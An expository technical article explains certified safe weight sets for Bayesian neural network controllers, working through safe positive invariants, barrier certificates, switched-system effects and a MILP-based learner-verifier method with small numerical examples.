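# Certified safe weight sets for Bayesian neural network controllers

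## Bayesian controllers and why they are unsafe by default

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Each draw of the weights gives one ordinary network, so a BNN that controls a vehicle or a robot is a probability distribution over controllers. With the usual training methods, that distribution gives some probability, often a tiny one, to every region of weight space, including regions whose networks would crash the system. A certified safe weight set is a region of weight space with a proof that the system never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs, as long as every draw comes from that region. The designer then rejects all draws from outside it. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) posed the problem and gave a first method for computing such sets.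 *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave a second.

### The closed loop

A controller acts on a system over and over. At step t the system is in a state x(t), a list of numbers such as a position and a velocity. The controller takes the state as input and puts out an action u(t), and a known function f, the dynamics, turns the two into the next state:

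x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Each action changes the state that the controller receives next, so the system and its controller form a closed loop. The problem also specifies a set of initial states, where a run may begin, and a set of unsafe states, which no run should enter. A trajectory is the infinite sequence of states and actions that one run produces.

One of the test problems that Lechner and colleagues used is small enough to follow by hand. Its state has two coordinates, here written p and v because they behave like a position and a velocity:

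v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.2·u(t)

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.3·v(t+1) + 0.05·u(t)

The system limits the action to between −1 and 1, as a motor would. Runs can start with p and v anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, and a state is unsafe if either coordinate reaches 1.2 in absolute value. Without control, any nonzero v carries p steadily outwards until it crosses the unsafe limit.

The controller is a small neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases (which count as weights from here on) and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to every entry. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) specifies that the last layer has no ReLU, so actions can take either sign. The networks in the experiments have one hidden layer of 16 neurons, but two neurons are enough for the system above. The hand-made rule u = −(0.5p + v) pushes back against position and velocity.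 It is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, since −z = ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z). When the system starts in the corner p = v = 0.6, the rule gives the action −0.9. The position grows for a few steps, peaks near 0.73 and then shrinks.

### From one controller to a distribution

Ordinary training ends with one weight vector. Bayesian training begins with a prior, a distribution p(w) over weight vectors that the designer fixes in advance, and updates it on a data set D by Bayes' rule:

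p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The result is the posterior. In control, the data can be pairs of states and good actions. Zeng and colleagues generated such pairs for several nonlinear systems using model predictive control, which optimises over a short future window at every step, and then trained BNNs on them.

The nonlinearity of the network puts the exact posterior out of reach in general, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference, the approximation that matters most here, picks the best member q of a simple family of distributions. The family is usually the one in which every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and training adjusts all the means and deviations to maximise

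E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term is larger when the drawn networks fit the data better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. From here on, "posterior" means this approximation q. Treating the weights as independent is a considerable simplification, because in a trained network one weight can often compensate for another, and q cannot represent this.

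Setting every weight to its posterior mean gives the mean network, an ordinary deterministic controller. Because ReLU is not linear, the mean network's action generally differs from the average action of the controllers drawn from the posterior.

A distribution over controllers is useful because it can represent uncertainty, of which Lechner distinguishes two kinds. One comes from ambiguous data, where the same input goes with several plausible outputs. The other comes from missing data. Networks that agree on familiar states may disagree widely on states far from the training set, and the size of the disagreement can serve as a warning. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2019) that used this uncertainty in a vehicle-style setting with several sensors, running a BNN controller on each and applying the action with the least uncertainty. They also argue that a BNN's redundancy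 makes control more robust. Neither their experiments nor those of Lechner and colleagues test that claim; both papers start with a BNN controller and study how to make it safe. Whereas Lee's design uses uncertainty to choose among actions, the controllers in both papers draw a weight vector from the posterior and apply the resulting network's action, so uncertainty about the weights becomes randomness in behaviour.

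### Why some draws are unsafe

A Gaussian density has unbounded support, meaning that it is positive on the whole real line. The actions inherit this property from the weights. For a fixed state and fixed hidden-layer weights, the hidden neurons have fixed outputs h₁, …, hₙ. The action is then b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, which is Gaussian because the bias b and the output weights wᵢ are independent Gaussians. Its variance is at least that of b, which is positive. This holds for any hidden-layer weights, so every interval of actions, however remote, has positive probability in every state.

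A better approximation of the posterior would not remove the problem. If the prior is Gaussian and the likelihood p(D | w) is positive for every w, as with Gaussian noise on the recorded actions, the exact posterior is positive for every w too.

An actuator's physical limits keep actions bounded but do not prevent bad ones. As an example, we make only the output bias of the hand-made controller random, with mean 0 and an illustrative standard deviation of 0.5. In the corner p = v = 0.6, the mean action is −0.9. A full push in the wrong direction, u ≥ 1, needs a bias of at least 1.9, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 7 in 100,000. It moves the system to p = 0.89, v = 0.8. A second full push from there needs a bias of at least 2.245 (probability about 4 in a million) and moves the system to p = 1.24, past the limit, even though both actions are within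 the motor's range.

The risk also depends on how often the controller draws its weights. If it draws new weights at each step, the two pushes have a joint probability of about 3 in 10 billion. If it draws once and keeps the weights for the whole run, a single bias above 2.245 produces both pushes, which makes the same accident nearly 14,000 times as likely. Lechner and colleagues define a trajectory to allow a new draw at every step, which includes runs with constant weights as a special case.

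These figures are small, and a narrower posterior would make them smaller, but they never reach zero. This is what Lechner and colleagues mean when they call BNNs "usually unsafe by default".

### Sure safety and safety forever

Whether a controller with a tiny probability of failure is safe depends on the definition of safety. A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance that a run reaches an unsafe state, while sure safety requires that no permitted trajectory reaches one. A trajectory is permitted if it starts in an initial state and each of its actions lies in the support of the controller's action distribution at that state, so an action with probability 10⁻²⁰ counts as much as one with probability one half. Any Gaussian BNN fails this standard on the system above. Lechner and colleagues still adopt it because they consider even a small failure rate too high for a large fleet of vehicles.

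A finite-horizon guarantee covers the first T steps of a run, while an infinite-horizon guarantee covers all of them. The difference is very large for a controller that keeps drawing fresh weights. In the example, twelve full pushes in a row raise v by 2.4, enough to carry any state that is still safe over the limit. Such a streak has probability at least δ > 0 wherever it begins, so the probability of staying safe for 12n steps is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The controller may therefore well be safe for an hour with probability very close to one and still be safe forever with probability zero. The argument doesn't usefully predict when failure will occur, because δ is so small here that the implied waiting time is extremely long.

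Earlier work on BNN controllers gave probabilistic guarantees over finite time horizons. According to Lechner and colleagues, Michelmore and colleagues (2020) derived statistical guarantees by sampling runs of the closed loop. Reachability analysis is stricter. It computes a tube of states that contains every possible trajectory from the initial set, so all runs are safe if the tube contains no unsafe states. However, the analyses that Lechner and colleagues cite for neural network controllers cover only bounded time.

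Simulation can show that a controller is unsafe, since one bad run is enough, but no finite number of finite runs can prove that one is safe for all time. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each all end without a failure. We can then be 95% confident that the failure probability for runs of that length is below about 0.3%, but this bound does not cover step 1,001 or anything after it. For example, a quantity that starts at 0.01 and grows by 0.1% per step is 0.027 after 1,000 steps, which looks harmless, but it passes 1.2 at around step 4,800.

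### Safe positive invariants

What can establish it is a set of states that the system never leaves. For a fixed deterministic controller π, a set Inv is a safe positive invariant if

1. it contains every initial state;
2. whenever a state x lies in Inv, the next state f(x, π(x)) lies in Inv as well;
3. it contains no unsafe state.

We can prove by induction on time that such a set guarantees safety forever. The initial state x(0) lies in Inv by condition 1. If x(t) lies in Inv, then x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) lies in Inv by condition 2. Every state of every trajectory therefore lies in Inv, and by condition 3 none of them is unsafe. Because condition 2 concerns a single step, checking it once for each state in the set covers trajectories of any length.

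Finding an invariant set is hard, and the obvious candidates fail even in the two-dimensional example. The set of all states that are not unsafe is too large because it includes states from which no controller can keep the system safe. For example, from p = v = 1.1, even the hardest possible braking leads to p = 1.32. The square of initial states is too small because the hand-made controller takes the system from the corner of the square to p = 0.681 and v = 0.42, outside the square, in the first step. An invariant has to lie between these two sets.

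For that controller the disc p² + v² ≤ 0.72 works. It contains the initial square, whose corners lie exactly on its edge, and it stays well clear of 1.2. Inside it the action never exceeds √0.9 ≈ 0.95 in size, so the cut-off at 1 never comes into play, and one step of the closed loop gives

p(t+1) = 0.945·p(t) + 0.19·v(t)

v(t+1) = −0.1·p(t) + 0.8·v(t)

The new value of p² + v² is about 0.903p² + 0.199pv + 0.676v², which is less than the old value for every state except the origin, where both are zero. A state that starts in the disc therefore stays in it, and the controller is safe for all time.

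The random bias from before violates the second condition. When the state is in the corner, a bias of 1.9 sends it to p = 0.89, v = 0.8, which is outside the disc. With random weights, the induction holds only if one step from any state in the set stays in the set for every weight vector that the controller may draw. If the weights are Gaussian, the controller may draw any real vector, so the condition must hold for all of them.

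### Barrier certificates

Many physical models run in continuous time, with dynamics ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. These models have no discrete steps, so induction over steps does not apply. The counterpart of the invariant is a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose zero level separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) develops a worst-case version of the technique, which covers all trajectories, and a stochastic version, which bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Neither version requires computing a probability by simulation, and the worst-case version avoids computing the reachable states explicitly.

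Zeng and colleagues take the worst-case version from them. Let Ψ be the domain in which the model applies. A differentiable function B on Ψ is a barrier certificate for the closed loop if

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x;
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x;
3. at every x in Ψ with B(x) = 0, the rate of change of B along the dynamics is positive.

That rate of change, the Lie derivative of B, is the sum over all coordinates of ∂B/∂xᵢ times fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is the rate at which xᵢ changes.

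To see why this suffices, suppose that some trajectory reaches an unsafe state. B starts at zero or above and ends below zero, so by continuity there is a last moment at which it equals zero. B is negative right after that moment, so its rate of change at that moment cannot be positive. But condition 3 requires it to be positive, so no such trajectory exists. The states with B ≥ 0 play the same role as Inv in discrete time. The guarantee holds only while the trajectory stays inside Ψ, and Zeng and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of safety.

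For example, a mass on a line with position p and velocity v has dynamics ṗ = v and v̇ = u, with the controller u = −(p + v). Initially, p and v are both within 0.5 of zero, and a state is unsafe if |p| or |v| is at least 1.2. The function B = 1 − p² − pv − v² is at least 0.25 on the initial states and at most −0.08 on the unsafe states. Along the dynamics, B changes at the rate p² + pv + v², which equals 1 wherever B is zero, so B satisfies all three conditions.

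The circular candidate B = 1 − p² − v² meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its rate of change, 2v², is zero at the point p = 1, v = 0 on the zero level. The system is still just as safe. Neither a failed candidate nor a computer search that finds no certificate is evidence that a system is unsafe.

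## What makes a set of weights safe

Each certificate described so far proves that one fixed controller is safe, but a safe weight set needs a proof that covers every network whose weights are drawn from it. Lechner et al. define such sets for discrete time, and Zeng et al. define them for continuous time. The two definitions allow slightly different behaviour.

### Two definitions

Suppose the controller has n weights with posterior means μ₁, …, μₙ. For a radius ε between zero and infinity, Lechner and colleagues define the weight box around the means as

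W_ε = [μ₁ − ε, μ₁ + ε] × … × [μₙ − ε, μₙ + ε]

Traj_ε is the set of all trajectories in which the weight vector drawn at every step lies in the box W_ε. W_ε is a safe weight set if every trajectory in Traj_ε is safe, and the problem is to determine whether this holds. When ε = 0, W_ε contains only the mean network. When ε = ∞, the problem is to determine whether the unrestricted BNN is safe. The formal definition gives all weights the same radius, but the experiments measure the radius in standard deviations.

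The certificate, called a W_ε-safe positive invariant, is a safe positive invariant with a stronger condition 2. It is a set Inv of states that, as before, contains every initial state (condition 1) and no unsafe state (condition 3). Condition 2 now requires that for every state x in Inv and every weight vector w in W_ε, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) is also in Inv, where π_w is the network with weight vector w.

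Continuous time has no steps at which to draw weights, so Zeng and colleagues replace the sequence of draws with a path w(t) through weight space. Their set W can be any subset of the posterior's support, not just a box. The path is a continuous instantiation from W if it lies in W at every time t ≥ 0 and is locally Lipschitz, meaning it changes at a bounded rate over any short stretch of time. At time t, the controller applies the action that the network with weights w(t) gives in state x(t). W is a safe weight set if, for every continuous instantiation from W, no trajectory that starts in an initial state reaches an unsafe state while it remains in the domain Ψ.

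Both definitions cover a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them. The discrete-time definition also allows a new draw at every step. The continuous-time definition, read literally, does not cover a controller that redraws its weights every second, because it requires the weights to follow a continuous path and each new draw makes them jump.

### One invariant for every weight

Let W be any set of weight vectors. If some set Inv satisfies the three conditions above with W in place of W_ε, then every trajectory whose weights all come from W is safe forever.

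The induction is the same as for a single controller, except that the controller's weight vector w(t) can change at each step t. If x(t) lies in Inv, then x(t+1) = f(x(t), π_w(t)(x(t))) also lies in Inv by condition 2, because w(t) belongs to W.

The proof makes no assumption about how the controller picks its weights. They could be independent random draws, one draw kept for the whole run, or the choices of an adversary who watches the state and picks the worst weight vector in W each time. The proof also doesn't depend on the weights' probabilities, so a designer can change the distribution within W without repeating it. Any subset of a safe weight set is also safe.

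Lechner and colleagues prove the theorem for boxes. The converse is also true. Suppose every trajectory with weights from W is safe, and let R be the set of states that these trajectories visit. R contains the initial states because the trajectories start there. If x is in R, some sequence of weights from W led to it, and one more step with any weight vector in W leads to a state in R. Every state in R is safe by assumption. R is therefore a shared invariant, and in discrete time a set of weights is safe exactly when a shared invariant exists. When a search such as the learning method in the next section finds none, either the set is unsafe or the search missed an invariant, perhaps because its candidates cannot represent the shape of R.

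In continuous time, a barrier certificate B can play the same role. Its first two conditions concern only states and are unchanged. The third now requires that, at every state in Ψ where B is zero, B increases under every network with weights in W. B then rises from zero whichever weights the controller applies next, so no trajectory can cross to the unsafe side. A shared barrier certificate therefore also covers redrawing the weights, which the definition leaves out, provided that they change only finitely often in any bounded time.

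### An example with one weight

Consider a system with one state coordinate and a controller with one weight:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), where u(t) = −w·x(t)

Let w be Gaussian with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2. Runs start with |x| at most 0.6, and a state is unsafe if |x| is at least 1.2. Without control the state grows by 20% per step. With control, each step multiplies it by 1.2 − w, which is 0.5 for the mean network.

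If w lies between 0.2 and 2.2, the factor 1.2 − w lies between −1 and 1, so |x| never grows. The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 then satisfies all three conditions for all these weights, so [0.2, 2.2] is a safe weight set. No larger set is safe, because a weight outside [0.2, 2.2] gives a factor greater than 1 in absolute value, and a controller that keeps this weight eventually drives every nonzero state past the limit. The state goes from 0.6 to beyond 1.2 in 8 steps with w = 0.1 and in 694 steps with w = 0.199.

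The posterior probability of [0.2, 2.2] is 0.994. Almost all of the remaining probability lies below 0.2, because 0.2 is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, while 2.2 is 7.5 standard deviations above it. The largest safe box centred on the mean is [0.2, 1.2], with radius 2.5σ and probability 0.988, because any wider centred box would include weights below 0.2. It leaves out the weights between 1.2 and 2.2 even though they are all safe. This lowers the probability by 0.6 percentage points here, but the loss can be far greater with hundreds of weights, as the section on certified mass explains.

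Without any rejection, if the controller draws once per run, about one run in 160 gets an unsafe weight and fails, unless it starts at exactly zero. If the controller draws a new weight at every step, a run that starts at 0.6 can fail only if the product of the factors reaches at least 2 in absolute value. The typical factor is 0.5, so the probability that this ever happens is below one in ten billion. Redrawing makes this controller much less dangerous on average because a bad weight rarely lasts. But sure safety has to hold for every sequence of draws, however unlikely, and redrawing creates many more sequences to cover.

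### Safe weights that are unsafe together

In the one-weight example, every weight that is safe when kept for a whole run is also safe in any mixture with the others. That is not true in general. Take two coordinates and two actions,

p(t+1) = 0.5·p(t) + u₁(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5·v(t) + u₂(t)

with a linear controller u₁ = a·v, u₂ = b·p that has the two weights a and b. Runs start with |p| and |v| at most 0.4, and a state is unsafe if either coordinate reaches 1.2 in absolute value. The weight vectors (a, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the closed-loop matrices

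M = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and N = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

The only eigenvalue of each matrix is 0.5, so under either controller alone the state shrinks to zero in the end. It may grow first. From the corner p = v = 0.4, the weights (2, 0) take p to 1.0 in one step, and then to 0.9, 0.65 and so on downwards. The run stays safe, and so does every other run with these weights, because the hexagon

|p| ≤ 1 and |p| + 4|v| ≤ 2

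is a safe positive invariant. It contains the initial square and no unsafe state. After one step |p| is at most half of |p| + 4|v|, hence at most 1, and the new value of |p| + 4|v| is at most 0.5|p| + 4|v|, hence at most 2. Swapping p and v gives a hexagon that proves (0, 2) safe.

Now let the controller alternate. From the corner, (2, 0) leads to p = 1.0, v = 0.2. One step with (0, 2) then leads to p = 0.5, v = 2.1, far past the limit. If the alternation continues, every two steps multiply the state by

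NM = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

which has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so the state more than quadruples every two steps.

The two safety proofs are correct, but they rely on different invariants. The state p = 1.0, v = 0.2 lies in the hexagon for (2, 0) but outside the hexagon for (0, 2), which requires |v| + 4|p| ≤ 2, because here the sum is 4.2. If the second controller takes over in this state, it starts from a state that its proof does not cover. By the converse above, no other invariant can prove the pair safe, since an unsafe trajectory exists.

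Control theorists know this effect from switched systems, which consist of several dynamical systems, called modes, and a signal that selects the active one. It is easy to construct examples in which every mode is stable but switching between them makes the system unstable, as *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) recounts. The standard remedy is a common Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and decreasing under every mode. The states where this function is below a given level form a shared invariant. A common Lyapunov function guarantees uniform stability under arbitrary switching, and converse theorems show that one must exist whenever the system has this stability (Liberzon, 2023). This parallels the two-way result for invariants.

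A search for a common Lyapunov function can fail on a stable system if it considers only quadratic functions, whose level sets are ellipses. Liberzon describes a 1999 example by Dayawansa and Martin in which two linear modes are stable under all switching but have no quadratic common Lyapunov function. He also describes a case where stability is guaranteed. If the matrices of stable linear modes commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter, no switching can destabilise the system. Plain numbers always commute, which is why switching was harmless with a single state coordinate and a single weight. The guarantee does not cover the matrices M and N, because they do not commute.

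Discrete-time linear systems have an exact stability test based on the joint spectral radius, the highest long-run growth rate per step that any ordering of the matrices can produce. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched affine systems* (2021) restates the result that a finite set of matrices is stable under arbitrary switching if and only if its joint spectral radius is below 1. In that case, some norm, a way of measuring the size of a state, exists in which every matrix in the set shrinks every nonzero state. Balls in that norm are shared invariants. For M and N, the joint spectral radius is about 2.12, the square root of 4.49, and alternating between the two matrices attains it. Even a value below 1 would not prove safety, because a ball large enough to contain the initial states might also contain unsafe ones.

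### Redrawing weights and uniting sets

A controller that draws its weights once per run is safe if each weight vector in the set has its own invariant, but one that redraws at every step needs a single invariant that works for all of them. Requiring a shared invariant is therefore stricter than necessary for a controller that draws once per run, and may make the certified set smaller than it has to be. For example, the set containing only (2, 0) and (0, 2) is safe if the controller draws once per run but unsafe if it redraws at every step.

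Under an intermediate rule, the controller in the example could keep each weight vector for at least five steps. From anywhere in the initial square, each of (2, 0) and (0, 2) brings the state back into the square within five steps and keeps it there, and neither coordinate ever exceeds 1.0. Every redraw then happens inside the initial square, so the controller is safe in whatever order the two weight vectors come. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) contains a comparable case in continuous time, with two linear modes that are unstable under arbitrary switching but stable when the system may switch only in certain small regions of states. Such a rule can make a larger set of weights usable, but the guarantee holds only if the software redraws when the rule allows.

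The union of two certified sets is always safe if the controller draws its weights once per run, because each run uses weights from only one of the sets. If the controller redraws its weights at every step, the union is safe if and only if the two sets share an invariant. The designer can test this by checking whether the invariant that certifies one set is also closed under all weights in the other. If neither set's invariant works for the other, a third invariant may still work for both.

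The union of two safe weight sets can be unsafe even if the sets overlap. The weight vectors (a, 0) with a between 0 and 2 form a safe set, since the hexagon for (2, 0) is closed under each of them. The vectors (0, b) with b between 0 and 2 form another. The two sets share the point (0, 0), but their union is unsafe because it contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Uniting safe sets is much simpler for networks outside a closed loop. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) calls a weight vector safe if its network maps every input in a given set to an output in a given safe set. It defines the maximal safe set of weights as the set of all such vectors, which *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) calls the "set of safe weights". Because each network is judged alone, the union of any two safe boxes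 is also safe, and if the boxes are disjoint, their probabilities can be added. A controller that redraws its weights does not, in general, have a maximal safe set. In the example, a set containing all safe weight sets would have to include both (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no set that includes both is safe.

Once the designer fixes the invariant, the largest safe set consists of all weight vectors under which that invariant is closed, and any union of boxes inside this set is also safe. Zeng and colleagues use a similar approach in continuous time. They fix one barrier certificate and a set of safe actions, then collect many boxes that all satisfy the certificate.

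The definition alone does not require the shared certificate. A continuous path cannot cross a gap between two boxes of weights, so under the definition the union of two separated safe boxes is always safe. But a controller that redraws its weights does jump between boxes, so it needs the shared certificate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to a system that obeys its equations exactly, so the guarantee holds for a real machine only if the machine meets the same premises. The one-weight example shows that even a small deviation can matter at the edge of the certified set.

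The model of the dynamics has to be exact. If the true growth factor of the uncontrolled system is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the safe weights lie between 0.25 and 2.25. A controller with the certified weight 0.2 then multiplies the state by 1.05 at every step, so a state that starts at 0.6 passes the limit in 15 steps.

Both definitions assume that no outside force acts on the system. Suppose wind can add up to 0.05 to the state at each step. With w = 0.2, the controller only holds the state where it is, so a steady push of that size moves it from 0.6 to 1.2 in 12 steps. If the proof accounts for the disturbance, the safe set shrinks only modestly, to weights between about 0.242 and 2.158, which still have probability 0.989. Both papers leave systems with random dynamics to future work.

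The controller also has to measure the state accurately. If it measures x + e instead of x, the next state is (1.2 − w)·x − w·e, so the weight multiplies the measurement error. An error of at most 0.05 can shift the state by up to 0.01 per step when w = 0.2 and by up to 0.11 when w = 2.2. At w = 2.2, the controller reverses the sign of the state at every step without reducing its magnitude, and errors with the worst possible signs push the state from 0.6 past the limit in 6 steps.

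Every draw has to come from the certified set. Software that uses the last rejected draw after a fixed number of rejections violates this requirement, even if that rarely happens. In the example, a draw of −0.8 takes the state from 0.6 to 1.2 in one step.

Finally, the real system's timing has to match the model's. A discrete-time proof covers only the states at each time step, so a system that moves continuously could enter and leave an unsafe region between steps. The continuous-time definition assumes that the controller responds to the state at every instant. A digital controller that measures the state and then holds its action for a tenth of a second applies actions that the proof does not cover, unless the designer accounts for the delay separately.

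## Certifying one box of weights by learning an invariant

In discrete time, a box of weights is safe exactly when some set of states is an invariant for every weight vector in the box. Lechner and colleagues look for such a set by training a second neural network to classify states as inside or outside it. A solver then searches for a state and a weight vector that violate the invariant conditions. They add any violation to the training data and retrain until the solver proves that none exists. The training needs no guarantee of its own because the proof comes entirely from the solver.

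The solver has to cover infinitely many networks in one calculation, which it can do because a box of weights translates into simple bounds on each neuron.

### From weights to bounds

Take one neuron in the first layer of a controller for the two-dimensional system with position p and velocity v. It computes z = w₁p + w₂v + b and passes on ReLU(z). Suppose the posterior means of w₁, w₂ and b are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and the box has radius ε = 0.2. In the state p = 0.6, v = −0.4, the mean network gives z = 0. The largest possible z combines the largest w₁ and b with the smallest w₂, because v is negative:

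0.7·0.6 + 0.8·(−0.4) + 0.3 = 0.4

The opposite choices give the smallest possible z, −0.4. Every value in between is also possible. For example, moving all three numbers five eighths of the way from their means towards the upper combination gives w₁ = 0.625, w₂ = 0.875 and b = 0.225, and hence z = 0.25. So in this state, the weights in the box can give this neuron any input from −0.4 to 0.4, and no others.

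These bounds replace the weights with their means and ε, which are known numbers, so the bounds are linear in the state once the signs of its coordinates are known. If the solver treated both the weights and the state as unknowns, products such as w₁p would make the constraints nonlinear.

To handle the signs, Lechner and colleagues split each network input x into a positive part x⁺ = max(x, 0) and a negative part x⁻ = min(x, 0). With M for the mean weight and m for the mean bias, the bounds for a neuron with one input are

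(M − ε)x⁺ + (M + ε)x⁻ + (m − ε) ≤ z ≤ (M + ε)x⁺ + (M − ε)x⁻ + (m + ε)

With several inputs, the terms in x⁺ and x⁻ become sums over the inputs. The upper bound in the paper's main text has a wrong variable, but the proof in the appendix has the correct one.

Without the split, the method would be unsound. In the state p = v = −0.6, using the smallest weights for the lower bound and the largest for the upper gives −0.76 ≤ z ≤ −0.84, which no number satisfies. The solver would find no violation there, whatever the controller does. Later layers don't need the split because ReLU outputs are never negative. A first layer with fixed weights doesn't need it either.

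The ReLU itself is not linear, but one variable that can only be 0 or 1 makes up for this. Let l < 0 and u > 0 be bounds on z that hold for all states under consideration, let h be the neuron's output, and let d be the new variable. The constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the constraints force h = z, so the neuron is active. If d = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is inactive. For the example neuron and states with |p| and |v| up to 1.2, the bounds are l = −2.38 and u = 2.58. The code by Lechner and colleagues uses this encoding, which they took from earlier work by Tjeng and colleagues on the robustness of ordinary networks.

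The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. MILP solvers fix some of the 0/1 variables and let the others take any value between 0 and 1. If this easier problem has no solution, they discard every case with those fixed values.

The finite bounds l and u require a bounded set of inputs and a finite ε. For unbounded sets, Lechner and colleagues suggest Reluplex, an extension of the simplex algorithm that handles ReLUs directly. For nonlinear constraints, they suggest solvers for nonlinear real arithmetic, which can represent a 0/1 variable d as a real number with d(d − 1) = 0. Both methods generally scale worse than MILP.

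### Why the encoding is exact

This encoding raises no false alarms, at least for a feed-forward network considered outside a closed loop. Lechner and colleagues prove that the encoding's constraints have a solution with an allowed input and an unsafe output if and only if some network in the box maps some allowed input to an unsafe output. Many other methods for analysing neural networks can raise false alarms because they replace the true set of outputs with a larger one.

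If such a network exists, the values of its neurons solve the constraints. Conversely, given a solution, we can construct the weights one neuron at a time. The solution gives each neuron a value z within its bounds, and by continuity some choice of the neuron's incoming weights and bias produces exactly that value, as in the example with z = 0.25. No two neurons share incoming weights or biases, so these choices never conflict. Together they form one weight vector in the box, and the network with those weights produces the unsafe output.

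The proof requires a box, in which each weight can vary independently, and a network that uses each weight only once. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many places in an image, so choosing the weights separately at each place could give the same weight different values. The bounds would still cover every network in the box, but they would also include combinations that no single network can produce.

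Exactness also depends on the solver treating the state as a single unknown shared by all neurons. Simple interval arithmetic passes only each neuron's range to the next layer, so it loses track of how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is at most 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 because each term alone can reach 1.

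In a closed loop, each time step uses one state and one weight vector, so the encoding describes the possible actions at that step exactly. Two copies of the encoding in sequence would describe two steps and allow the weights to change between them. This suits a controller that redraws its weights at every step. For a controller that draws its weights once per run, the second copy would include behaviour that cannot occur.

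### The learner

The second network, g, has fixed weights and takes a state x as input and outputs one number. The candidate invariant is the set of states x with g(x) ≥ 0.

Training uses two datasets. D_spec contains states labeled 1 if they should be inside the set and 0 if they should be outside. It starts with random samples of initial states, labeled 1, and unsafe states, labeled 0. D_ce starts empty and will hold counterexamples, which are pairs (x, x′) where x is inside an earlier candidate set and x′, which the controller can reach from x in one step, is outside it.

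The loss is

L(g) = average over D_spec of L_cls(g(x), y) + λ · average over D_ce of L_ce(g(x), g(x′))

where y is the label and λ sets the importance of the counterexamples. The first term is an ordinary classification loss. In practice it can be the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−g(x))) for label 1 and log(1 + e^(g(x))) for label 0. The second term is

L_ce(z, z′) = 1[z > 0] · 1[z′ < 0] · L_cls(z, 0) · L_cls(z′, 1)

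where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A counterexample can be fixed by removing x from the set or by adding x′ to it. If x is an initial state, it must stay in the set, so x′ has to be added. If x′ is unsafe, x has to be removed. Training can reduce the product in the second term by lowering g(x) or raising g(x′), and the product vanishes once either value has crossed zero. Training can therefore make whichever change fits the rest of the data.

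The paper also proves that a true invariant minimises this loss. The proof replaces the logistic loss with the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a correctly classified state and 1 for a misclassified one. A true invariant has zero loss on D_spec because it contains all initial states and no unsafe ones, and zero loss on D_ce because it never contains x without x′. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. The 0/1 loss has no useful gradient, and the logistic loss is positive for every network. Zero loss on a finite sample does not prove invariance either, so the solver has to check every candidate.

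### The verifier

The solver checks the candidate in three stages. It first looks for a step that leaves the set, by solving

maximise g(x) − g(x′) subject to g(x) ≥ 0, g(x′) < 0, x′ = f(x, u)

where u is an action that some network in the box produces in state x. The program contains the constraints for the controller, with its weights replaced by bounds, and two copies of g, one for each state. Maximising the difference selects the worst counterexample, which goes into D_ce.

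If no step leaves the set, the solver looks for an initial state with g(x) < 0, and then for an unsafe state with g(x) ≥ 0. It adds any such state to D_spec with the correct label. The first check alone is not enough, because if g is negative everywhere, the candidate set is empty and no step can leave it. After any check fails, training resumes with the enlarged data and produces a new candidate. If all three searches find nothing, the candidate is a shared invariant and every trajectory with weights from the box is safe.

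The hand-made controller u = −(0.5p + v) from the first section shows what a counterexample looks like, even with ε = 0. Suppose the first candidate is the square in which |p| and |v| are at most 0.65:

g = 0.65 − max(|p|, |v|)

A network with four hidden neurons can compute g, since max(|p|, |v|) is half the sum of |p + v| and |p − v|. The square contains all initial states and no unsafe ones. The worst step starts in the corner p = v = 0.65 and leads to p = 0.738, v = 0.455, where g is about −0.088. The learner receives this pair of states, but the printed loss would ignore it, because g is zero in the corner and the formula requires z > 0. If the formula used z ≥ 0, which matches the definition of the set, the pair would add about 0.51 to the average over D_ce.

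No rectangle with sides parallel to the axes can be an invariant of this system, so making the square wider does not help. The rectangle would have to contain the initial square, so v would be at least 0.6 in its upper right corner. One step from that corner raises p by 0.3v + 0.11u, which is at least 0.07 even with the hardest braking, u = −1, so the state leaves the rectangle. An invariant must therefore leave out states where p and v are both large and have the same sign, which means its boundary has to slant. A network with one hidden layer can produce such a boundary, made of straight pieces that change direction only where a neuron switches on or off.

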